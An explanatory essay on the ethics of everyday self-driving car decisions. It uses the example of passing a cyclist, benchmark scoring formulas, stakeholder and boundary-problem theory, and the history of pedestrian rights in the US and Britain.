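# Whose Values Should a Self-Driving Car Reflect? Road Users, Their Claims and Their Expectations

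## Why ordinary driving means choosing between people's interests

An automated vehicle (AV), or self-driving car, does all the driving itself, at least on some roads, without a human watching over it. Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5, and AVs are levels 4 and 5 on the scale as described in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* by Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues (2023). They found no privately owned car licensed to drive at those levels. Company-owned taxis have developed faster. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

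A self-driving car shares the road with people who want different things from it. Its occupant wants to arrive, a cyclist ahead wants room, and the driver behind wants everyone to get moving. Human drivers settle these conflicts as they arise, mostly without noticing. A company that builds driving software has to settle them beforehand for every car it runs, so somebody must decide whose interests and opinions shape the software. Each conflict in ordinary traffic has lower stakes than the crashes that public debate has focused on, in which a car must hit one person or another, but such conflicts come up on almost every trip.

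### How the car picks a path

Descriptions of automated driving usually have three steps, and Waymo (2024) describes its own system in the same order. The car perceives its surroundings with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and microphones. It predicts what other road users will do. Then it plans a trajectory, which is a path and speed for the next few seconds. Typically, the planner evaluates several trajectories and picks one, the car drives the first part of it, and the process repeats with new information.

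*Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) simulates a car coming up behind a slower vehicle on a suburban two-way road while two others approach in the opposite lane. The planner updates its decision every five seconds. At 20, 25 and 30 seconds it finds no feasible way past, so the car stays back. After that it has a workable path, which it refines at 35, 40 and 45 seconds.

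Designers have several ways of making the car pick. In a rule-based planner of the kind that *MomADv2* (2026) describes, the software simulates each candidate, gives it a score for safety, progress and comfort, and takes the highest:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau_i} \text{Score}(\tau_i)$$

where each $\tau_i$ is one candidate trajectory. Other systems learn to drive from examples or from trial and error. Waymo trains its software in simulation with rewards and penalties, as Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains, and a second model, the Critic, flags driving that falls short on safety, legality, smoothness or comfort. A separate layer on board then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Some competitors rely more on a single learned system that runs from sensor data straight to driving. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut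 to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, calls that risky, though he is hardly a neutral party.

The dispute matters less to the question of values than it might seem, because people choose between interests in both kinds of planner. In a rule-based planner, an engineer writes down the weights. In a learned planner, people choose the driving it learns from, the behaviour that earns a reward and the limits that a final check enforces, though the choice between interests is harder to find there.

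### A cyclist, a double line and two minutes

Take a car travelling at 30 mph that comes up behind a cyclist riding at 15 mph. A double line down the middle of the road forbids overtaking across it. The opposite lane is empty for now. (The scene is adapted from one that Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put to experts in interviews.)

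The car can stay behind the cyclist. A mile takes two minutes at 30 mph and four at 15 mph, so following for one mile delays the occupant by two minutes and anyone queueing behind by about the same. It can squeeze past inside its own lane, which saves the time but frightens and endangers the cyclist. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) cites official figures of 1,166 cyclists killed and about 50,000 injured on American roads in 2023, and attributes a disproportionate share of severe injuries and deaths to overtaking. Or the car can cross the line, which gives the cyclist plenty of room and saves the two minutes, but breaks the law and relies on the lane staying empty.

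At least four choices in this scene depend on values: how fast the car goes, how much clearance it leaves, who gives way to whom, and when, if ever, the car may break a rule. None of these choices can be neutral. Even a very cautious speed carries some risk, since a car moving faster than walking pace cannot always stop for a child who runs out at the last second.

NAVSIM, a benchmark on which researchers compare driving software, makes it possible to see such settings as numbers. In its first version, as *FlowR2A* (2026) sets out, a planned trajectory receives the score

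$$PDMS = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC stands for causing no collision and DAC for staying on the drivable surface; failing either can wipe out the whole score. EP is progress along the route, TTC is keeping clear of imminent collisions, and C is comfort, which *PlanWAM* (2026) defines by limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. The second version is stricter:

$$EPDMS = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

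It adds terms for traffic lights (TLC) and lane keeping (LK), and replaces the comfort term with two others (HC and EC). It also gives weight to driving in the right direction (DDC), which previously had none. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), a car that travels 6 metres or more in an oncoming lane within one second scores zero on DDC. A car at 30 mph covers more than 13 metres in that time.

The second version also has a filter that matters for the cyclist. If the human driver in the recorded scene scored zero on a term, the software gets full marks for that term.

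The table applies these formulas to the three options, assuming that 30 mph counts as full progress (so following earns half), that passing either way loses the marks for lane keeping, and that everything else goes well. The last column covers the case where the human driver had crossed the line.

| Option | First version | Second version, no filter | Second version, filter applied |
|---|---|---|---|
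| Stay behind the cyclist | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Cross the double line | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Crossing the line drops from joint best option to worst when one term is moved to a different place in the formula. It becomes joint best again if a human driver has crossed the line on that road before. Squeezing past the cyclist ranks first or joint first in every case. The formula ignores the gap between car and cyclist unless a collision is imminent, and the only comfort it counts is that of the people inside the car.

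The ranking also depends on how the benchmark measures progress. *MomADv2* describes it as comparing the car's progress with what a reference planner could safely achieve. If that planner would stay behind the cyclist, a car that does the same gets full marks for progress, and the score doesn't count the occupant's two minutes.

NAVSIM is a research tool, not the software of any taxi fleet. A company could add a term for clearance, but it would then have to choose the distance and the weight. Researchers have not settled even the simpler terms. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no standard definition of progress, and three of the designs it covers give the software extra reward for overtaking at what their designers consider minimal risk. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) worked through one published reward function in which a clean one-kilometre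 drive earned 1,003 points: 1,000 for distance, 3 for the gain in speed, and no deduction for collision damage or for leaving the lane. Once distance and damage are scored on one scale, some number of extra metres makes up for a given amount of damage, whether or not anybody intended that.

Verbal judgements hide the same trade-off. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from the claim that present software passes cyclists too cautiously and human drivers pass them too aggressively. "Too cautiously" there means that passing takes too long, but a cyclist might disagree about how much caution is too much.

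### From one driver's judgement to a fleet's policy

A human driver behind the cyclist has the same three options, and people don't generally think she needs a theory of whose values to reflect. Why would a company need one?

Part of the reason is that a fleet makes the same choice many times. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles and meets this situation once every 1,000 miles, or 200,000 times. If following the cyclist for a mile adds two minutes each time, the occupants lose about 6,700 hours in total. If the fleet passes close instead, and one such pass in 100,000 seriously injures the cyclist, it injures two people. Both rates are invented, but the point does not depend on them. A driver who takes a one-in-100,000 risk will almost certainly never learn that it was a risk, but a company whose fleet takes it repeatedly should expect injuries, even though it cannot know who will be hurt.

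The company also chooses in advance. A driver can see that a cyclist is wobbling or has a child on the back. Designers must decide beforehand which of these details should matter and how much, and they will miss some. But they have more time than a driver to measure, test and ask people, so it is reasonable to demand that they do.

Finally, the people who decide how the car drives are not on the road with it. They run no risk of a collision, and their paying customer is the passenger. Crashes are bad for business, so they still have reason to be careful, but they may never hear about a cyclist whom the car frightened without injuring. Waymo lists feedback from riders and communities among the things that guide its improvements, but it must also decide how much weight to give a cyclist's complaint relative to a passenger's.

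### Himmelreich's argument about mundane traffic

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich made the best-known case for taking such situations seriously. He criticized the trolley case, which he defines by three conditions: a collision is imminent and unavoidable, the agent can choose who is harmed, and the outcome of each choice is certain. These cases had come to dominate public and academic discussion, as Basl and Behrends also observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*.

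Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, grants that trolley cases, however rare, will happen given enough driving, but he worries that their conditions fit together badly. A car that cannot avoid a crash has often lost the control it would need to choose its victim, and a car that still has that control can often avoid the crash. Trolley cases also suit software that follows explicit principles better than software that learns, and they leave out the uncertainty that all real driving decisions involve. Finally, they are about what one person should do, while people who disagree deeply need a way to settle on a shared rule, which he calls a political problem and not a moral one.

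Crosswalks and left turns, by contrast, raise two challenges that he calls specificity and scale. Human drivers know what "slow down" means without spelling it out, but software needs an answer that accounts for the car close behind and how likely pedestrians are on this street at this hour. Scale matters because small differences in driving, repeated many times, add up to sizeable numbers of injuries and deaths. He summarizes this as "Algorithms become policy" in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*.

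The challenge of specificity is somewhat less pressing now that learned systems handle much that nobody could write down as a rule. But Himmelreich anticipated this reply, arguing that software that copies human drivers also copies their faults, such as yielding differently according to a pedestrian's age, race and income. He cites research in Portland, where twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians as white ones before they could cross, and Black pedestrians waited a third longer. Engineers who use learned systems may not have to write the rule, but someone still has to decide which human habits the car should keep.

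In the magazine, Himmelreich says outright that mundane situations are harder than extreme cases, which he calls a distraction. The academic paper makes a more careful claim, that trolley cases are useful in teaching, in experiments and in isolating single values, but ordinary traffic should get more attention. That claim is easier to defend, because a choice between two deaths is surely hard too. The cyclist case is hard in a different way, because it involves time, fear, legality and a small chance of injury, which affect different people and have no common unit.

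Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, reaches a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. She argues that an automated car makes a long sequence of decisions based on probabilities, so the moral choices lie in the objectives that engineers give it. She mentions planning research from 2015 on when to pass a slower vehicle, which took account of two preferences of the person in the car: reaching the goal quickly and riding comfortably.

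### Whose claims, and what kind

The cyclist, the occupant and the driver who may come round the bend in the opposite lane are all stakeholders, because the car's driving affects their interests whether or not anyone consults them. A stakeholder has standing only when the people who decide how the vehicle behaves take that stakeholder's values into account. The benchmark sums above give the occupant standing by counting progress and comfort, but they include the cyclist only as someone not to hit.

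People's expectations of the car can be predictive (beliefs about what it will do) or normative (beliefs about what it ought to do). The cyclist may predict a close pass, because cars so often pass close, and still think it wrong. A preference, by contrast, is what a person would choose for herself. An occupant who is late for a meeting may prefer that the car cross the line while believing that it should wait. The rules of the road, meaning the traffic laws and official codes of a given place, may match any of these or none.

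Deciding how the car should treat the cyclist then means answering four questions. The first is who counts. The second is what those people expect, in either sense, and how to measure it. The third is what rule should combine their claims into one way of driving when they conflict. Seth Baum, writing on the ethics of AI in general, called these three decisions standing, measurement and aggregation. The fourth is who gets to make them, given that the cyclist never agreed to share the road with the company's software.

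## Who counts as a stakeholder in road traffic

A company that would rather not choose between the occupant and the cyclist might try to leave the choice to society by building a car that learns from people how to drive and then does what people on the whole want. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examined plans of this kind for AI in general. They rest on what he calls social choice ethics, the idea that an AI should act on the combined ethical views of society. He finds this idea in "bottom-up" ethics, in which a machine picks up values from the people around it much as a child does. He also finds it in "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they could think as well as it does.

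Baum objects that society has many possible combined views, not a single one for a machine to find. The result depends on how designers decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

Even when opinions are counted honestly, the result can depend on whose views are counted and how they are weighted. Suppose 1,000 people ride in a town's driverless taxis and 500 others cycle there. The taxi company asks whether its cars should squeeze past cyclists or wait behind them. Of the passengers, 650 say pass and 350 say wait. Of the cyclists, 50 say pass and 450 say wait. If the company counts only its passengers, passing wins. If it counts everyone once, waiting wins by 800 to 700. If it counts each person's view once per trip, and each passenger makes two trips for every one a cyclist makes, passing wins by 1,350 to 1,150.

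Even when a car reflects only one person's values, its behavior can depend on how those values are measured. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would be quick, while one that followed her questionnaire answers would save energy.

A self-driving car cannot work out for itself whose values to count, because any procedure it uses to learn them already includes some people and leaves out others. Baum compares this with the history of voting, in which women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Designers therefore have to make ethical decisions about whom to include even if they plan to defer to society. The same is true if they write their own principles into the car, since someone must decide whose harm to count before the car can follow a rule such as "minimize total harm".

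### The car that learns from its occupants

Baum's main example of standing is about speed. Driving faster saves the occupants time, while driving slower saves energy and is better for almost everyone else. The manufacturer may let occupants choose the driving mode, especially if they own the car. The car also needs a default for occupants who never choose. Under social choice ethics, it would learn that default from the habits of those who do. This design gives no standing to anyone outside the car, and Baum worries that the car would go faster and pollute more as a result. He cites a study that found energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car is programmed, which would add up to an enormous amount across a global fleet.

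The 13% is the width of a range. Mersky and Samaras simulated cars under several rules for following the vehicle ahead and estimated that fuel economy could change by between −3% and +10%. After Baum's paper was accepted, *Corrigendum to 'Fuel economy testing of autonomous vehicles'* (Samaras and Mersky, 2018) fixed errors in two of the rules and narrowed the range to between −3% and +5%, a spread of 8 points. The car-following rules also had little to do with an occupant's hurry, and in the corrected results a longer gap between vehicles improved fuel economy.

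Researchers at NREL, an American government energy laboratory, found a similar figure in real driving. In their data from Volvo cars, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, cut fuel consumption by 5 to 7%. The researchers warned that many such cars together could make traffic worse, because each takes a moment to detect that another has changed speed. The official American fuel test missed all such effects because its design excludes the ways automated features change a vehicle's movement, as ACEEE (2021), a group that promotes energy efficiency, pointed out.

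Baum's point still holds with the smaller number, since even a few percent matters across a large fleet. His example assumes that people in a car mostly want speed. But a passenger may also cycle, have a child who does, or prefer that the car stay behind the cyclist. The passenger's preferences then reflect the cyclist's interests, but only as far as the passenger cares about them, and a cyclist who thinks that isn't far enough has nobody to complain to.

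### The people around the car

Occupants are the easiest group to include. They chose the ride, they or someone else paid for it, they can complain or go elsewhere, and they face some of the danger. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, argue that the industry promises safety without specifying whose. They discuss a 2016 remark by Christoph von Hugo, then in charge of driver assistance at Mercedes-Benz. He said that if the car can save only one person for certain in a crash, "Save the one in the car". The reasoning was that the car knows more about its occupants than about anyone outside.

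Other scholars have read the remark differently, and such crashes are rare. Borenstein and his co-authors worry more about how the same reasoning affects everyday engineering. A company has better data on its passengers, who are also its customers, so it has two reasons to keep improving their safety and to neglect other people's.

Pedestrians have the most to lose from such neglect. In March 2018 (the paper's date of 2019 is a mistake), an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the preliminary accident report, the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic driving. It relied on the employee at the wheel to step in, but the system was not designed to alert her. Smooth driving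 is a reasonable goal, since sudden stops for false alarms jolt the people inside and endanger those behind, but Uber pursued it by removing a protection that a pedestrian turned out to need.

Cyclists are harder to detect, so some people have proposed that they carry electronic beacons. Borenstein and colleagues grant that beacons could help where a car's cameras recognize some skin tones less reliably than others. But cyclists would have to buy, wear and maintain a device to protect themselves from someone else's car. If only some did, designers might come to rely on the signal, and a cyclist who forgot her beacon could be in more danger than before. Borenstein and colleagues see the same shift of responsibility in advice that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng gave to pedestrians: "Please be lawful and please be considerate". The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that self-driving cars were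 supposed to eliminate traffic deaths without anyone having to retrain the public.

Drivers of other vehicles share the risk and the delay. They also have an interest in being allowed to drive. Sparrow and Howard, whom Borenstein and colleagues quote, argue that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars are safer for third parties than human drivers are.

Residents may never encounter the car on the road, but they live with its noise and any traffic it brings to their street. A measure that helps one neighbourhood can harm another. Borenstein and colleagues note that if a city lowers the speed limit where cars and pedestrians mix, vehicles may take other routes and shift the danger to those routes.

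Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2019), in an earlier version of the paper, rightly list manufacturers as stakeholders, alongside occupants and non-occupants, because the car's driving affects manufacturers' sales, reputation and legal liability. But manufacturers already make the decision, so counting their interests a second time, as one group among many, would give them more influence than anyone else. They also have an interest in which options are considered. The 2020 paper argues that automated buses and trains might do more for safety than private automated cars, and that companies selling cars have little financial reason to discuss that possibility.

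Any list of stakeholder groups soon becomes incomplete. Rental electric scooters, for example, appeared in American cities within a few years, and car software had to account for riders whom nobody had consulted.

### Nine people who drive for a living

Professional drivers share the road with automated vehicles all day and may also lose their work to them. *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with nine people who had at least two years of paid driving experience, held between December 2019 and March 2020. Four drove trucks, and the other five drove for Uber or Lyft and were mostly students earning extra money. In interviews of 30 to 70 minutes, the researchers asked about hard moments on the road, self-driving technology and how the drivers felt about the job. They then compared the answers with five claims from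 an earlier study of experts.

The experts and the drivers disagreed most clearly about the work itself. The experts had called driving jobs "unsatisfying and potentially unhealthy", and so thought that losing them might not be bad if other jobs were available. None of the nine drivers agreed. They did agree with the experts that employers should be open about what was coming and that automation would change transport greatly, though one trucker hoped it never would. The drivers had no common view on retraining or on who should deal with the consequences.

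The interviewees also raised matters that a designer could easily miss. One was that a driver can step in or call for help if one passenger threatens another. An Uber or Lyft driver described people running in front of his car and doubted that pedestrians would make allowances for a driverless one. A trucker complained that the people who make rules for truckers "have never been in the truck". Throughout the interviews, the researchers found a fear of going unheard.

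Nine interviews can show that a concern exists but not how common it is. The researchers cite a rule of thumb that six interviews uncover about 80% of the themes in a group, but their nine people came from two quite different groups. They also spoke only to people still in the job, and those who hated driving had presumably left. So their claim that the interviews "disconfirmed" what the experts said is too strong, particularly as one Uber or Lyft driver said that driving full time would be an "unimaginable hell". Drivers' opinions also can't confirm a forecast about the transport industry.

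Almost all of the drivers thought automation was at least ten years away. They were wrong about taxi work in some cities, where Waymo's driverless taxis arrived sooner. The paper reports that none had seriously considered another career if automation came early, although one driver it quotes said he had plans.

Professional drivers have interests both as road users and as workers, and different decisions affect each. How much room a robotaxi leaves when it merges in front of a truck affects the trucker as a road user, but not the trucker's livelihood, which depends on whether companies may run driverless trucks at all. A company that asked truckers only about merging distances could claim to have consulted them without addressing their complaint about jobs.

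### Reasons to include someone

Exposure to risk is the most obvious reason to count someone as a stakeholder. It covers everyone the car might hit, and because risk comes in degrees, designers can also use it to decide whom to worry about most. But it leaves out people the car affects without endangering, such as a resident kept awake at night or a driver stuck in a queue for two minutes.

Unlike most people inside a driverless car, the people outside it have not consented to its use. In a 2016 interview with Love for *The Loneliness of the Ethical Driverless Car*, the law professor Ryan Calo compared safety rules for cars with New York's letter grades for restaurants. A grade works because the diner can read it and walk away, whereas a person hit by a driverless car never agreed to any such arrangement. Borenstein and colleagues go further and describe driverless cars on public roads as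 a large experiment without anything close to informed consent from the people around them.

Nobody consents to human drivers either, and if each person's consent were necessary, a single objector could keep every car off the road. Lack of consent makes better sense as a reason for a public procedure. If enough passengers refuse rides, the company will notice, but a cyclist can't refuse to meet the car, so she needs some other way to be heard.

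Cyclists' legal right to use the road explains why their claims are more than requests for kindness. In Britain, for instance, people may walk or cycle on most public roads without a licence, while drivers need one. Pedestrians and cyclists have this right whether or not they are anybody's customers, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how others use the road. A legal right is also too narrow a test of who counts as a stakeholder, because a pedestrian who crosses where the law forbids it may have no right to be in the way but still has as much interest in staying alive as anyone else.

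Vulnerability is how badly a collision would hurt someone. It is a good reason to protect a pedestrian more than a truck driver, but a poor test of who counts as a stakeholder, because the truck driver is one too.

Being affected at all is the only one of these grounds that covers every group above, including residents and people who would lose their jobs. The other grounds then help decide how much protection each person should have, and through what channel. But a test this inclusive may not limit who counts as a stakeholder.

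### The boundary problem

Political theorists face the same problem, which they call the boundary problem, when they ask who should vote. A group cannot settle its own membership by vote, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies to F. G. Whelan, who concluded that democratic theory cannot solve the problem. To show why existing borders are not an adequate answer, Arrhenius imagines a referendum in which Americans choose between testing a nuclear weapon over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, and testing it near the border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. If only Americans vote, a procedurally sound majority vote could shift the harm to Mexicans.

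When Stockholm held a referendum on charging drivers to enter the city, only its residents could vote, but the Institute for Futures Studies' *Who Decides who Gets to Decide?* observes that people living just outside were perhaps the most affected.

In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini sets out three main answers to the boundary problem of who should have a say in a decision: everyone it affects, everyone subject to it, or everyone who shares national, social or cultural ties.

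Defining stakeholders by shared ties might suit a city with its own driving customs, but it would leave out a tourist crossing the street. Defining them as the people subject to a decision works well for traffic law, which binds everyone on the road, but less well for a company's software, because no cyclist has to obey a taxi firm. A fleet that always passes cyclists at the same distance arguably imposes a rule in practice, as Himmelreich's remark about algorithms becoming policy suggests. But cyclists would then count as stakeholders because the fleet affects them, which makes this second answer the same as the first.

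Arrhenius's example shows the appeal of the all-affected principle. The school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is no business of Icelanders, but the teachers' hair spray is if it damages the ozone layer. The standard objection is that the principle, applied thoroughly, would include nearly everyone in nearly every decision. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, describe Robert Goodin's version, which would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. Under this version, anyone could have a vote on robotaxis in Phoenix, since anyone might one day visit and cross the road in front of one, or feel the effects of its energy use. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and that under it the principle cannot draw the boundaries it was meant to draw.

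Robert Dahl supported the principle but saw further problems with it. It seems to require a different electorate for each decision and to give more influence to people with more at stake, who might simply be those who pay more tax.

Arrhenius replies by separating an ideal from a method. A utilitarian doesn't need to calculate the consequences of every act, and may do better by following simple rules that she judges by their results. Similarly, a city doesn't need to assemble everyone affected by a robotaxi. It can use the principle to judge a practical arrangement, such as a vote confined to residents, by whom it leaves out. I see nothing in the objection that counts against using the principle this way.

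Another reply narrows the interests that count. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, note that any full version of the principle must specify whether all interests matter or only especially significant ones, and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* limits the claim to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. These would surely include staying alive and being able to get about, but not avoiding a two-minute delay. The interests of the occupant behind the cyclist would then not count in the decision at all, which seems wrong.

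Asking who counts as a stakeholder is more useful for one decision at a time. Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that theorists should settle who belongs to the deciding group together with what the group decides and where its decisions apply. The gap a car leaves beside a cyclist matters mainly to people who use those roads. The gap it leaves behind another car also affects energy use, and therefore people far away, though each only slightly. Whether driverless trucks may operate matters to truckers across the country. Some decisions still have many stakeholders, but not every decision involves everyone.

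### Sorting a long list

In business studies, Mitchell, Agle and Wood proposed in 1997 that managers pay attention to stakeholders according to three attributes: their power to influence the company, the legitimacy of their relationship with it, and the urgency of their claim. The more of these attributes a group has, the greater its "salience". Groups with all three are "definitive" stakeholders. Groups with legitimacy and urgency but no power are "dependent", because they need someone else's power to get their claims met.

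Value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed for building people's values into technology, instead distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. The table applies both methods to a robotaxi service. Its entries are judgements, and some could be decided differently.

| Group | Power over the company | Legitimacy | Urgency | Direct or indirect |
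|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | High | Yes | Sometimes | Direct |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Low | Yes | Yes | Disputable |
| Other drivers | Low | Yes | Yes | Disputable |
| Residents | Some, through the city | Yes | Seldom | Indirect |
| Taxi drivers | Some, if organized | Yes | Yes | Indirect |
| Future generations | None | Yes | Disputable | Indirect |

Salience theory describes whom managers notice, and it fits the evidence rather well. Borenstein and colleagues remark that the problems of automated vehicles normally get little attention unless there is a fatal crash. A crash brings in reporters, courts and regulators, which gives pedestrians power they otherwise lack. The theory would be a perverse guide to whom a company ought to notice, because groups would gain attention for being able to cause trouble.

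Value sensitive design is better suited to that job because it makes designers look for people who will never be customers. But its distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders fits road traffic awkwardly. A cyclist doesn't use the taxi, but she watches it, signals to it and moves according to what she thinks it will do. She interacts with its driving more than a passenger looking at a phone does, yet the label "indirect" makes her sound secondary. When the list of stakeholders is long, Friedman and her colleagues suggest giving priority to indirect stakeholders whom the technology affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Neither method settles how to combine claims when a few people are strongly affected and many are slightly affected.

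### Being protected and having a say

Taking a person's values into account can mean protecting her interests or letting her influence the decision. A company that programs its cars to leave a wide gap around cyclists protects their interests, even if it never consults them. Fung and Gray classify a duty to review a decision's effects on people as a passive kind of influence, weaker than a vote.

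Arrhenius suggests a stricter test. A person has some influence over a choice between A and B if there is some possible pattern of everyone's preferences in which A wins if and only if she prefers A. A cyclist who fills in a feedback form passes the test only if some set of replies would require the company to change the gap. If the company is free to ignore the replies, she has given it information but has no influence in this sense.

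Protection without a say depends on designers knowing what people need, and continuing to care. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, adds that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces over which they have little or no control. But a say can also fail to protect people. Each cyclist in the invented town has a vote, yet the cyclists would still lose if there were only 200 of them. Most adults on the road therefore have a claim to both protection and a say. One claim applies without the other mainly for people who cannot speak for themselves, or who designers assume cannot.

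Disabled pedestrians belong to the second group. Suppose a car is programmed to allow people ten seconds to cross a 12-metre road, based on a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second. Someone who walks at half that speed needs twenty. Designers can make the car wait for her, but they may not think of it, and she could tell them. Borenstein and colleagues give the example of a car that warns pedestrians with a distinctive sound, which does not help someone who cannot hear it. Disabled people may also want to use automated taxis, so nobody should assume which side they would take. They do not need others to speak for them, and Dubljević and colleagues name people with mobility limitations among the groups whom researchers should interview next.

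Children need strong protection because they are small, unpredictable and poor judges of speed. It is less clear whether they should have a say. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, but thinks that excluding them may matter little as long as their parents have standing. In traffic, parents' standing is not enough, because a parent late for work may want to drive quickly down a street where other people's children play. A ten-year-old can also say which crossing frightens her, and this is useful evidence however much weight her views are given.

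Self-driving cars can protect animals, but animals can hardly have a say in how the cars behave. Large animals such as deer get some protection incidentally, because hitting one is dangerous for the people in the car. A squirrel gets no such protection, and braking hard for it may endanger the driver behind. Borenstein and colleagues set animals aside for simplicity while granting that they raise significant ethical questions. Baum argues that sentient animals have a serious claim to standing, but admits that cows and frogs can't answer questionnaires and that people would have to guess what their behaviour means. Humans will have to decide how much delay or risk a squirrel is worth.

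Future generations cannot be observed, so Baum would have living people speak for them as proxies. Otherwise their interests depend on how much people alive today care about the future, which researchers cannot measure consistently. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which the rates at which people discounted future gains and losses ran from −6% to infinity, a rate at which the future counts for nothing. But if each living and future person had an equal vote, future people could so outnumber the living that their proxies would win every vote, including one on how closely a taxi may pass a cyclist today. A limit on the fleet's energy use would protect future people where the car's driving affects them, and leave the passing distance to people who are on the road now.

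## How law and custom shape what road users expect of each other

The cyclists, drivers and pedestrians a company might consult already have expectations of cars. They learned them among human drivers, partly from the rules of the road and partly from what other people usually do. Law and habit often disagree, and both have changed a great deal in a century. A designer who uses present expectations as the standard for a self-driving car therefore also adopts the outcome of older disputes about who must give way to whom.

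### How American pedestrians lost the street

Before 1920, people in American cities crossed the street wherever they liked, walked in the roadway and let their children play there. The law mostly supported them. The historian Peter Norton, in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, quotes a 1926 survey of Chicago traffic that found no law to stop a pedestrian from using any part of any street at any time. In 1921 a judge struck down a rule in Joliet, Illinois, that made pedestrians cross at right angles or on crosswalks. Two years later a judge in New York's traffic court said that driving was a privilege the state could restrict or withdraw.

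Cars made the old habits deadly, and by 1923 they were killing 17,000 to 18,000 Americans a year, three-quarters of them on foot, as Norton says in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*. Juries usually sided with the pedestrian, as did many police officers and newspapers. Charles Hayes, the president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his friends that the bad publicity could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. His solution was to persuade city people that streets were for vehicles.

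Rules alone did not keep pedestrians out of the roadway. In 1912, Kansas City became the first American city to arrest jaywalkers, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a collection of articles on history. But a safety expert there reported that when police tried to stop pedestrians, some women used their parasols on the officers, and the police relaxed enforcement. Motoring interests, who had begun to call themselves "motordom", therefore tried to change social norms and engineering standards as well as the law.

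Supporters of the car used the word "jaywalker" to make crossing in the middle of the street seem ignorant, since a "jay" was a country bumpkin. Norton told the University of Virginia (2006) that the word strengthened cars' claim to the street by casting doubt on whether pedestrians belonged there. By 1930 people routinely applied it to behaviour that nobody would once have criticized, and most agreed, readily or grudgingly, that streets were chiefly for motor traffic. Traffic engineers had stopped blaming motorists for congestion and were trying to keep motor vehicles moving.

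Norton insists that this was neither a natural evolution nor the choice of a democratic majority. Still, fear might have cleared the streets without any campaign. A passage of his that Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021), in *Code, Culture, and Concrete*, quote leaves room for both explanations. When a car challenged them, most people on foot gave up the roadway as a practical necessity, and their new habit then lent support to those who claimed that pedestrians didn't belong there. On this account a predictive expectation came first: the car will not stop. It helped to produce a normative one, that the pedestrian ought to keep out of the way. (Norton's evidence is better for what judges, editors and angry letter writers thought than for what everyone else did.)

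This history makes present behaviour hard to interpret. A designer who watches a pedestrian wait at the kerb can't tell whether she thinks the car should go first or only that it would hit her if she stepped out.

### Britain's hierarchy of road users

The Highway Code, the official guide to using the roads in Great Britain, was at first closer to the motorists' side. Mervyn O'Gorman, the architect of the 1931 first edition, was vice-chairman of the Royal Automobile Club. Tennant and colleagues report that he urged tolerance for speeding drivers and wanted more control over how pedestrians crossed. The club and the Automobile Association advertised inside the covers.

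In January 2022 the UK government added a hierarchy of road users to the Highway Code. It puts those most at risk in a collision at the top, starting with pedestrians. Under Rule H1, people in charge of vehicles that can do the most harm have the greatest responsibility to reduce danger to others. Cyclists have a similar responsibility to reduce danger to pedestrians, and everyone remains responsible for their own safety.

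The Highway Code used to tell drivers turning at a junction to give way to pedestrians who had started to cross the side road. Under Rule H2, drivers should now also give way to pedestrians waiting to cross. Under Rule H3, drivers should not cut across a cyclist going straight ahead.

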